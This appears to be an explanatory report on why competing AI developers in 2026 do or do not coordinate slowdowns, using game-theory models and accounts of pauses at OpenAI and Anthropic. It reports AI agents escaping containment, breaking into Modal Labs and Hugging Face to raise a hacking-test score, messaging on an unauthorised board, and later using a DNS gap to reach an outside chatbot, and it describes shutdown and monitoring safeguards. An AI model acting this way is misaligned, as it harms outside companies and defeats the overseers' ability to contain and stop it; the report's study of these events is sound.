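# Voluntary and mandated slowdowns among competing AI developers: why coordination succeeds or fails

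## The companies, the kinds of slowdown, and how the question became practical in 2026

A slowdown in AI development is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, from a short delay to a full stop. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments, and for some years the people pressing for a slowdown were mostly academics, sceptics of AI and local opponents of data centres. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted one too. Their companies were still competing to build more capable models, and many of their staff said that no company could realistically slow down alone.

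### Who the rivals are and what they compete for

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google with its research arm Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. Chinese developers trail them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models were closing the gap by July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

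The companies compete first on how capable their models are, and capable models take an enormous amount of computing power. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls that around 2017 the company saw steady returns from larger computers and sought far more of them than it had planned, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Computers on that scale cost money, so the companies also compete for investors. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, and the company held its initial public offering on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Investors, in turn, look at customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic had had two profitable quarters, was talking of a $30 trillion potential market, and was beating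 OpenAI in the business OpenAI had pursued. The companies also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of the company's recruits chose it over other employers because of some responsible practice it was known for.

### What "slowing down" can mean

In a delayed release, a developer finishes a model but keeps it from customers for a while. This gives the public some protection against misuse, but it need not slow research, because the developer's own staff can use the model in the meantime. One chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks when employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release.

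In delayed training, the developer postpones the training run itself, so there is no new model for anybody to use. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it moved the pretraining of its next model (the long opening phase of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A developer can also train a new model, and in principle even sell it, but keep it out of its own research for a time. Anthropic announced such a limit together with the training delay. Its staff must now wait 14 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei said the period could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes.

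A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or capability research. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

The term "pacing" caught on in 2026. It means continuing at a limited rate so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei has been firm that it does not mean halting. The term helps build agreement partly because it leaves the rate open. Someone who supports pacing may mean a two-week wait before a model is used in the research effort, or an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is a much larger sacrifice.

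Slowdowns differ in what holds a company to them, as well as in what they consist of. At one end is the unilateral slowdown, which a company can start and end without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic's 14 days are an example. OpenAI's chief scientist likewise says the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when the need arises.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if named others act too, or only while they do. Anthropic made one in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and if systems existed for developers to verify that others around the world had really slowed or stopped. No such systems existed, so the promise did not yet require Anthropic to do anything, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start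 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the company short on specifics. By November Amodei was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in some tension with the June text, even allowing for its conditions.

In an industry agreement, several developers accept the same limit at the same time. Some forms run into legal trouble because competition law can restrict agreements among rivals to hold back. A mandate is a legal duty to slow or stop, backed by penalties. The mildest proposals, such as Pachocki's, would turn the companies' existing safety rules into binding requirements for continued development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Most kinds of slowdown can take any of these forms. For example, Anthropic now observes a waiting period by choice, and the legislation Amodei proposes would make a longer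 one mandatory for everyone.

### AI that builds AI

Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine clever enough to redesign itself would soon surpass human intelligence. For decades this was speculation. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's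 research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

If this continues, the date of a slowdown matters as well as its length. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. If all of that output turned into progress, which is a generous assumption, a six-week delay would forgo what used to be 24 weeks of advance. A company that delayed would therefore fall further behind a rival that did not. The delay would also be more useful to safety researchers, who would otherwise have six weeks to understand changes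 that once took nearly half a year to develop.

The real multiple is surely smaller. Anthropic thinks its staff guessed too high, and it has found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so part of the gain is held up waiting for review. Nearly all of this evidence comes from inside the companies, which have products to sell. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw in Anthropic's account "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing", along with a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic considers judgement about which goals to pursue the largest remaining gap, and it is unclear whether current training methods can close it. A slowdown aimed at recursive self-improvement is therefore a precaution against a process that has partly begun but may stall.

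### From April to September 2026

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. *When AI builds itself*, with its conditional commitment, appeared on 4 June. In late July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

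The event that people in the industry refer to most came between the June paper and the employees' statement. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI models that carry out many steps on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, the second of which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking skill. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, compared with the one or two suggested by early accounts, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Pachocki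 said the agents followed the rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of their other rules. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of his competitors sided with him within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay an hour after it appeared with the words "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed work. Berkowitz does not mention Meta in the account of that day, although some of its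 employees had signed in July.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do a great deal, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He offers no calculation for that interval, so it is best read as an informed worry. The claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI has better support, since he reports similar but milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

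Amodei also answers an obvious objection, that he saw little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023. The models of that time, he writes, were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so extra time would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

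1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access; Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

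Altman's endorsement was the most concrete. He said OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis approved of a general direction. None of the three, as Berkowitz quotes them, named a rate, a date or a length of delay. That same night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies under regulation. Karpf, by contrast, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially the company then winning the race.

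### The White House

Amodei's second and third steps both need the American government, and President Donald Trump's first answer was no. According to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026), he told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. He also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. On Monday 14 September he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's suspicion that the companies are asking for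 an advantage.

The administration's stance softened over the autumn. By the end of November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By Amodei's account, the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence had also advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But the accord did not require these measures, and the legislation Amodei wanted was still only an outline in his essay.

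The leaders of four rival companies had publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, and the White House had come to advocate something close to the first of Amodei's three steps. Eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic had delayed one training run and adopted a two-week wait. ABC News had pointed out in September that the companies could, in theory, slow their models' progress at any time. The practical question was what would turn shared approval of a slowdown into an actual one.

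## Why each developer keeps racing when all might prefer to go slower

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies were doing something that neither of them wanted. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has more than one explanation, and the explanations call for different remedies.

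### One choice, made once

Suppose two companies, A and B, must decide at the same time whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are points on an invented scale. If both slow down, each gets 4 because they keep earning money and safety work keeps up. If both race, each gets only 2 because neither gains a lead and both have worked less carefully. If only one races, it takes the other's customers and gets 5, while the other gets 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

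| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both companies race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help here, because a company that believed its rival's promise to slow would still race to get 5 instead of 4.

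The 5 rests on an assumption, however, which is that the lone racer comes through safely. Suppose A thinks that racing ahead alone carries a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out everything it would gain. Racing alone is then worth 60% of 5, which is 3. If B sees the danger in the same way, the table becomes:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

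Now A wants to slow if B slows (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

If A believes that B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. A company that thinks its rival will probably slow, but puts the chance at only 60%, therefore still has a higher expected payoff from racing.

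The more rivals a company has, the surer it needs to be that each one will slow down. Each of the five main American developers named in Section 1 has four domestic rivals. If one rival that keeps racing is enough to spoil the result, and the four decide independently, a company needs to be about 90% sure that each will slow down to be 2/3 sure that all four will.

### The same choice, again and again

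Frontier developers choose again with every training run whether to race or slow down, and each can respond to what the others did last time. These repeated choices can sustain cooperation even with the payoffs in the first table.

Suppose both companies slow for as long as the other does, and race forever after the first defection. A company that defects gains 1 point in that round, because it gets 5 where it would have had 4. In every later round it loses 2 points, because it gets 2 where it would have had 4. Let w be the weight the company puts on each round relative to the one before, from 0 (only the present matters) to 1 (the future matters just as much). The later losses then add up to 2w/(1 − w). Defection does not pay if that sum is at least 1, and this works out to

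w ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

That requirement is low enough that a company that valued next year's profits at half of this year's would meet it. The calculation assumes that the rival notices a defection at once. The longer a defection stays hidden, the more rounds the defector receives a payoff of 5. Racing in every round is also a stable outcome, so patience makes a slowdown possible but does not guarantee one.

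Cooperation is harder when the race has a finish line. The weight w depends both on how much a company cares about later rounds and on how likely it is that there will be a later round in which its rival can retaliate. If a company has a patience of 0.9 but sees a two-thirds chance that the race will be over by the next round, its effective weight is 0.3, and the threat of retaliation no longer restrains it. If both companies know which round is the last, they will race in that round because nothing comes after it. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start.

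The size of the prize matters even more than the chance that the race will end soon. If a company that races alone might win the whole market permanently, its payoff in the table could be 20 instead of 5. The required weight on the future then rises to (20 − 4)/(20 − 2), or about 0.89. A company with a patience of 0.9 would abandon the slowdown if there were even a 2% chance per round that the race was about to end.

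The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* extends this reasoning to conclude that no rational actor can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks the technology is, because the first developer past some level of capability would improve so quickly that the others could only capitulate. A commenter replied that the winner might lose control of its own AI, in which case the defector would lose along with everyone else and have no reason to cheat early. The author conceded that winning would then be a lottery, but held that checking on rivals would still be difficult. The commenter's objection seems logically right to me, and it is the step from the first table to the second.

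Whether AI development has a finish line is uncertain. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered the case for a finish line speculative and suggested that companies might instead compete perpetually to stay ahead, with no outright winner. But they also warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a one-shot game, even without a sudden leap. The growing use of AI to build AI makes this more likely.

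### "Racing to the Precipice"

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first true AI, and the race ends when one succeeds. The model draws each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.

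A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. Its value to the losing teams depends on their enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, which measures how much skill counts. Each unit of added chance is worth s times e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The safety level therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill counts for more, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning.

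In the other two cases, teams know their own skill only, or everyone's. With enmity at 1 and skill ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams cuts the 60% to 20%. Adding teams nearly always makes things worse, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and when there are many teams, the best one is rarely weak.

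The three researchers were surprised to find that knowing teams' skill levels increases the danger. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. Teams that know no one's skill, including their own, cannot tell whether the race is close, so they do not drop their precautions when it is.

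This result is not an argument against letting AI companies inspect one another. The information in the model is about how strong a rival is, whereas inspectors would report whether a rival is keeping to an agreed slowdown. The model includes no such agreement, and each team chooses its safety level once, with no chance to respond to another team's choice. Armstrong and colleagues also say that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

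The model also leaves out other things that matter in 2026. Its teams earn nothing before the finish, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell every AI model they build along the way. Its teams are all equally hostile to one another and agree on how dangerous a given shortcut is, and there is no government. The model is most useful for showing how a disaster can become likely among teams that all want to avoid one, and its percentages illustrate that mechanism.

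### Five factors, and the companies of 2026

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, identified five factors that make cooperation more likely in any table of this kind. One is trust, meaning confidence that the other side will cooperate. The other four correspond to the four payoffs: a high value for cooperating together ("shared upside"), a small loss from cooperating alone ("low exposure"), a small gain from defecting alone ("low advantage"), and a low value for defecting together ("shared downside").

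In the stag hunt above, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs can lower the confidence a company needs from 2/3 to 1/2. This happens if slowing together pays 5 instead of 4, slowing alone pays 1 instead of 0, racing alone pays 2 instead of 3, or racing together pays 1 instead of 2.

Trust among the companies was low before September; Berkowitz describes years of feuds between them. The chief executives' endorsements of a slower pace are weak evidence that they will slow down, because endorsements were easy to make and a company that meant to race would also have had good reason to make one. Admitting embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would, is better evidence because it makes cheating harder. Askell and colleagues add that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves, so some forgiveness is useful to keep a misread action from setting off a spiral of retaliation.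 They also point out that a company can defect without intending to. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company choosing to have them do so.

A slowdown would benefit all the companies by giving them time for safety research. Amodei claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that depends on how good the research is. There is also a political benefit. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.

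A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and some of its staff. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so its shareholders can sell when a competitor pulls ahead. Anthropic's training delay was short enough to limit the damage.

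Askell and colleagues expected a developer to gain most from racing alone when the front-runners are close together, since a short sprint can then change who leads. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI with business customers shows that the lead can still change hands. But Berkowitz says the choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". If so, a developer would gain only modestly more by racing alone than by slowing down with the others.

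The shared harm from everyone racing has changed the most. Before July, it was mostly a forecast. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, in effect asking his rivals to lower their estimate of what mutual racing is worth. The calls in Congress for a ban or a forced pause lower that estimate further.

The 2019 analysis by Askell and colleagues is too optimistic in one respect when applied to slowdowns. By cooperation, they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while companies kept competing in research. A slowdown restrains the research itself, so a developer that slows down alone loses more, and one that keeps racing while the others slow down gains more, than in the situation they analyzed.

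They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and the market already make unsafe products costly. In the first table, a penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Models in which companies can react

Twelve days after Amodei's essay, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government involvement. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a full stop) and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and a wider gap can make it more likely. A firm's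 profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the smaller rate β.

Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed compared with keeping pace with safety research. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk of disaster, measured as a rate, is below that figure, both firms are better off racing, and lasting restraint is impossible. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing reduces the firm's profit growth by a larger amount, (1 − g)α. If the risk exceeds even this amount, a leader gains by slowing on its own for a while, and all-out racing is no longer stable.

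When the risk is between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. In one worked example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, the risk is 0.9, and both firms would be better off if both paced. But if its rival will never slow down, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, a difference of about 1.5% that is enough to keep it racing.

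In this model, as in the repeated game, the threat of a future race can sustain pacing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, and harder when progress inside the companies is hidden. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader loses its lead. If safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader does not wait at all, so the model supports slowing down early rather than late.

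In their July paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine how trust affects a race in which each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. This is the 2/3 threshold again, except that firms can now wait and watch before they decide.

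Both papers model two identical firms that know how large the risk is and care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Executives who also care about other people would slow down more readily. More competitors would probably make agreement harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models only two players, lists this as a limitation, and notes that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

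Some researchers have turned such races into games for people and machines to play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns more points in every round by developing unsafely, and two unsafe players do better in that round than two safe ones. But the danger accumulates and can wipe out a player's total at the end. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 before accounting for the chance of being wiped out. Mutual safety is therefore better once that chance exceeds about 13%, even though unsafe development still earns more in any given round. In the experiment, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the one that is behind will be the hardest to keep in a slowdown.

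The human players' choices are a loose guide to what companies would do, and language models' choices are a less reliable one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopt more extreme policies than people do in this kind of race.

### Which game are the companies in?

People who doubt that a slowdown can work usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version for rival countries, in which each side's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A side that pauses alone therefore loses security, and both sides end up with less safety than would be best for the world. This conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides. It rests on the disputed assumption that rivals care about relative strength and put off dealing with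 the shared danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the harm from a catastrophe in the players' payoffs and varies its size. The players are also states, and each can either pause or race towards superintelligence, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the value of the prize, and both pause out of self-interest if they think it would do great harm. In a region between these, which the researchers call "trust", both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to stop. In another region, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to take advantage. Players are most inclined to race when they are nearly equal, and a smaller prize for the winner leaves more room for a pause.

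The players' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are in. The two tables at the start of this section show that a modest difference in belief can change the game. If racing alone would be worth 5 without a disaster, a chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 10% values it at 4.5, which is more than the 4 from slowing together. One who puts the chance at 40% values it at only 3. The first is in a prisoner's dilemma and the second is in a stag hunt, even though they run similar companies in the same market. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible may even prefer racing together to slowing together, and so have no reason to coordinate a slowdown.

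Opinions in 2026 differed at least that much. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Trump was calling the same fears a hoax.

One unworried company can be enough to make the rest race. If a company with the first table's payoffs faces one with the second's, the unworried company races whatever the other does. The worried company knows this, so it races too, to get 2 instead of 0. Its behavior would then look exactly like an unworried company's.

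The companies' behaviour is therefore little help in telling which game they are in. All of them race in a prisoner's dilemma, and all of them also race in a stag hunt when their confidence that the others will slow down is below the threshold. Hassabis's answer to a question in January is more useful. Asked about pausing if all his rivals did, he said "I think so", whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing. But such a company would gain by saying that it would pause, since its rivals might then slow down and let it get ahead. His answer is some evidence for the stag hunt, and it would be stronger if he had given something up by saying it.

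Someone designing a slowdown risks more by mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt than by making the opposite mistake. Askell and colleagues observe that any change to payoffs or trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is often not true. Credible reassurance that others will slow down may be enough for companies that would prefer to slow down together. If even one important developer would rather race alone, that reassurance gives it a chance to pull ahead, and the others need some way to make racing less attractive.

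## How one company stops its own work, and what a group of rivals lacks

OpenAI stopped parts of its own training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November, both without waiting for a rival to do the same. The dilemmas in Section 2 mostly don't arise inside a company, because the people who want to stop also manage the teams that would otherwise continue. A group of rivals has no substitute for most of that authority. All three stops left a fairly detailed public record of how it works.

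### OpenAI's two pauses

The August pause resulted from the Hugging Face break-in in July and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the sequence. Right after the break-in, the company halted its research models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the halted jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Engineers used the time to harden the research systems and extend the monitoring.

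Smaller training runs and tests continued during the two-week pause, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted. But the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and the company gave no date for starting it. OpenAI first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

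On 20 September, an agent was working on a research question in a training environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

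OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI planned to resume work after validating its fixes and completing another round of simulated attacks. In that round, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the repaired environments and found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one.

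OpenAI described the September escape as less serious than the July break-in, but it stopped more of its work in response than it had in the August pause. It could do this because it did not have to persuade anyone else that the escape, which involved a question to a chatbot, justified losing eleven days of training.

OpenAI also repaired the part of the process that had failed. Its *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job in which a research model produces output. The output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and it also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the new safeguards, explains that the halt happens in the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The 35-second delay comes from a temporary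 copy of each job's permission, and OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero. Some of this research is too large to stop by hand. For example, OpenAI had set 10,000 agents to work together on a single mathematical problem.

People now account for most of the delay. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, a highest-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

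### Anthropic's six weeks

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing Claude models stayed on sale and more than 100 technical employees moved from the teams that advance the frontier to safety and security work. The Straits Times reported that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

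*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. That assumes the whole delay carries through to the finished model, which it may not. Moving 100 people away from capability work could delay Anthropic by more than six weeks, and fewer security problems later could save some of that time.

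### What a stop requires

To stop work, someone must decide to stop, define what must stop, and issue an order that reaches every job. Someone must also check whether people comply and penalize those who don't, and the participants must share the losses in a way they can bear. A company's management is an enforcement point, meaning a person or body that can order every participant to stop and make the order effective.

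| What a stop requires | Inside one company | Among rivals with no common authority |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | Executives decide, with advice from staff and oversight from the board | Each company decides for itself |
| A scope | Engineers sort the company's own jobs and correct the list as they learn | The companies must agree on one definition for different methods |
| Reach | The company controls its servers and accounts | Nobody can halt another company's jobs |
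| Observation | Staff and automatic monitors watch the jobs | Companies rely on announcements and on any outside evaluators they admit |
| A penalty | Managers can withdraw access or dismiss people | Rivals can go back to racing, which also harms them |
| Sharing the cost | One budget covers the loss | The company that loses most has no claim on the others |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Disagreements can be bitter, but this process settles them. The 30-minute rule goes further by making stopping the default when staff are unsure. Among rivals, uncertainty leads to more training, because any company that isn't convinced it should stop keeps going, and so do the companies that would stop only if that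 company stopped too.

A group of companies would find it hard to decide what a pause should cover. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August, while Anthropic postponed pretraining in November. A joint ban on either kind of training would mainly affect the companies that had reached that stage. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer, but the companies would need a common way to measure capability. OpenAI has proposed one that relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published how its own scores changed over time. It has not said what the thresholds should be, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

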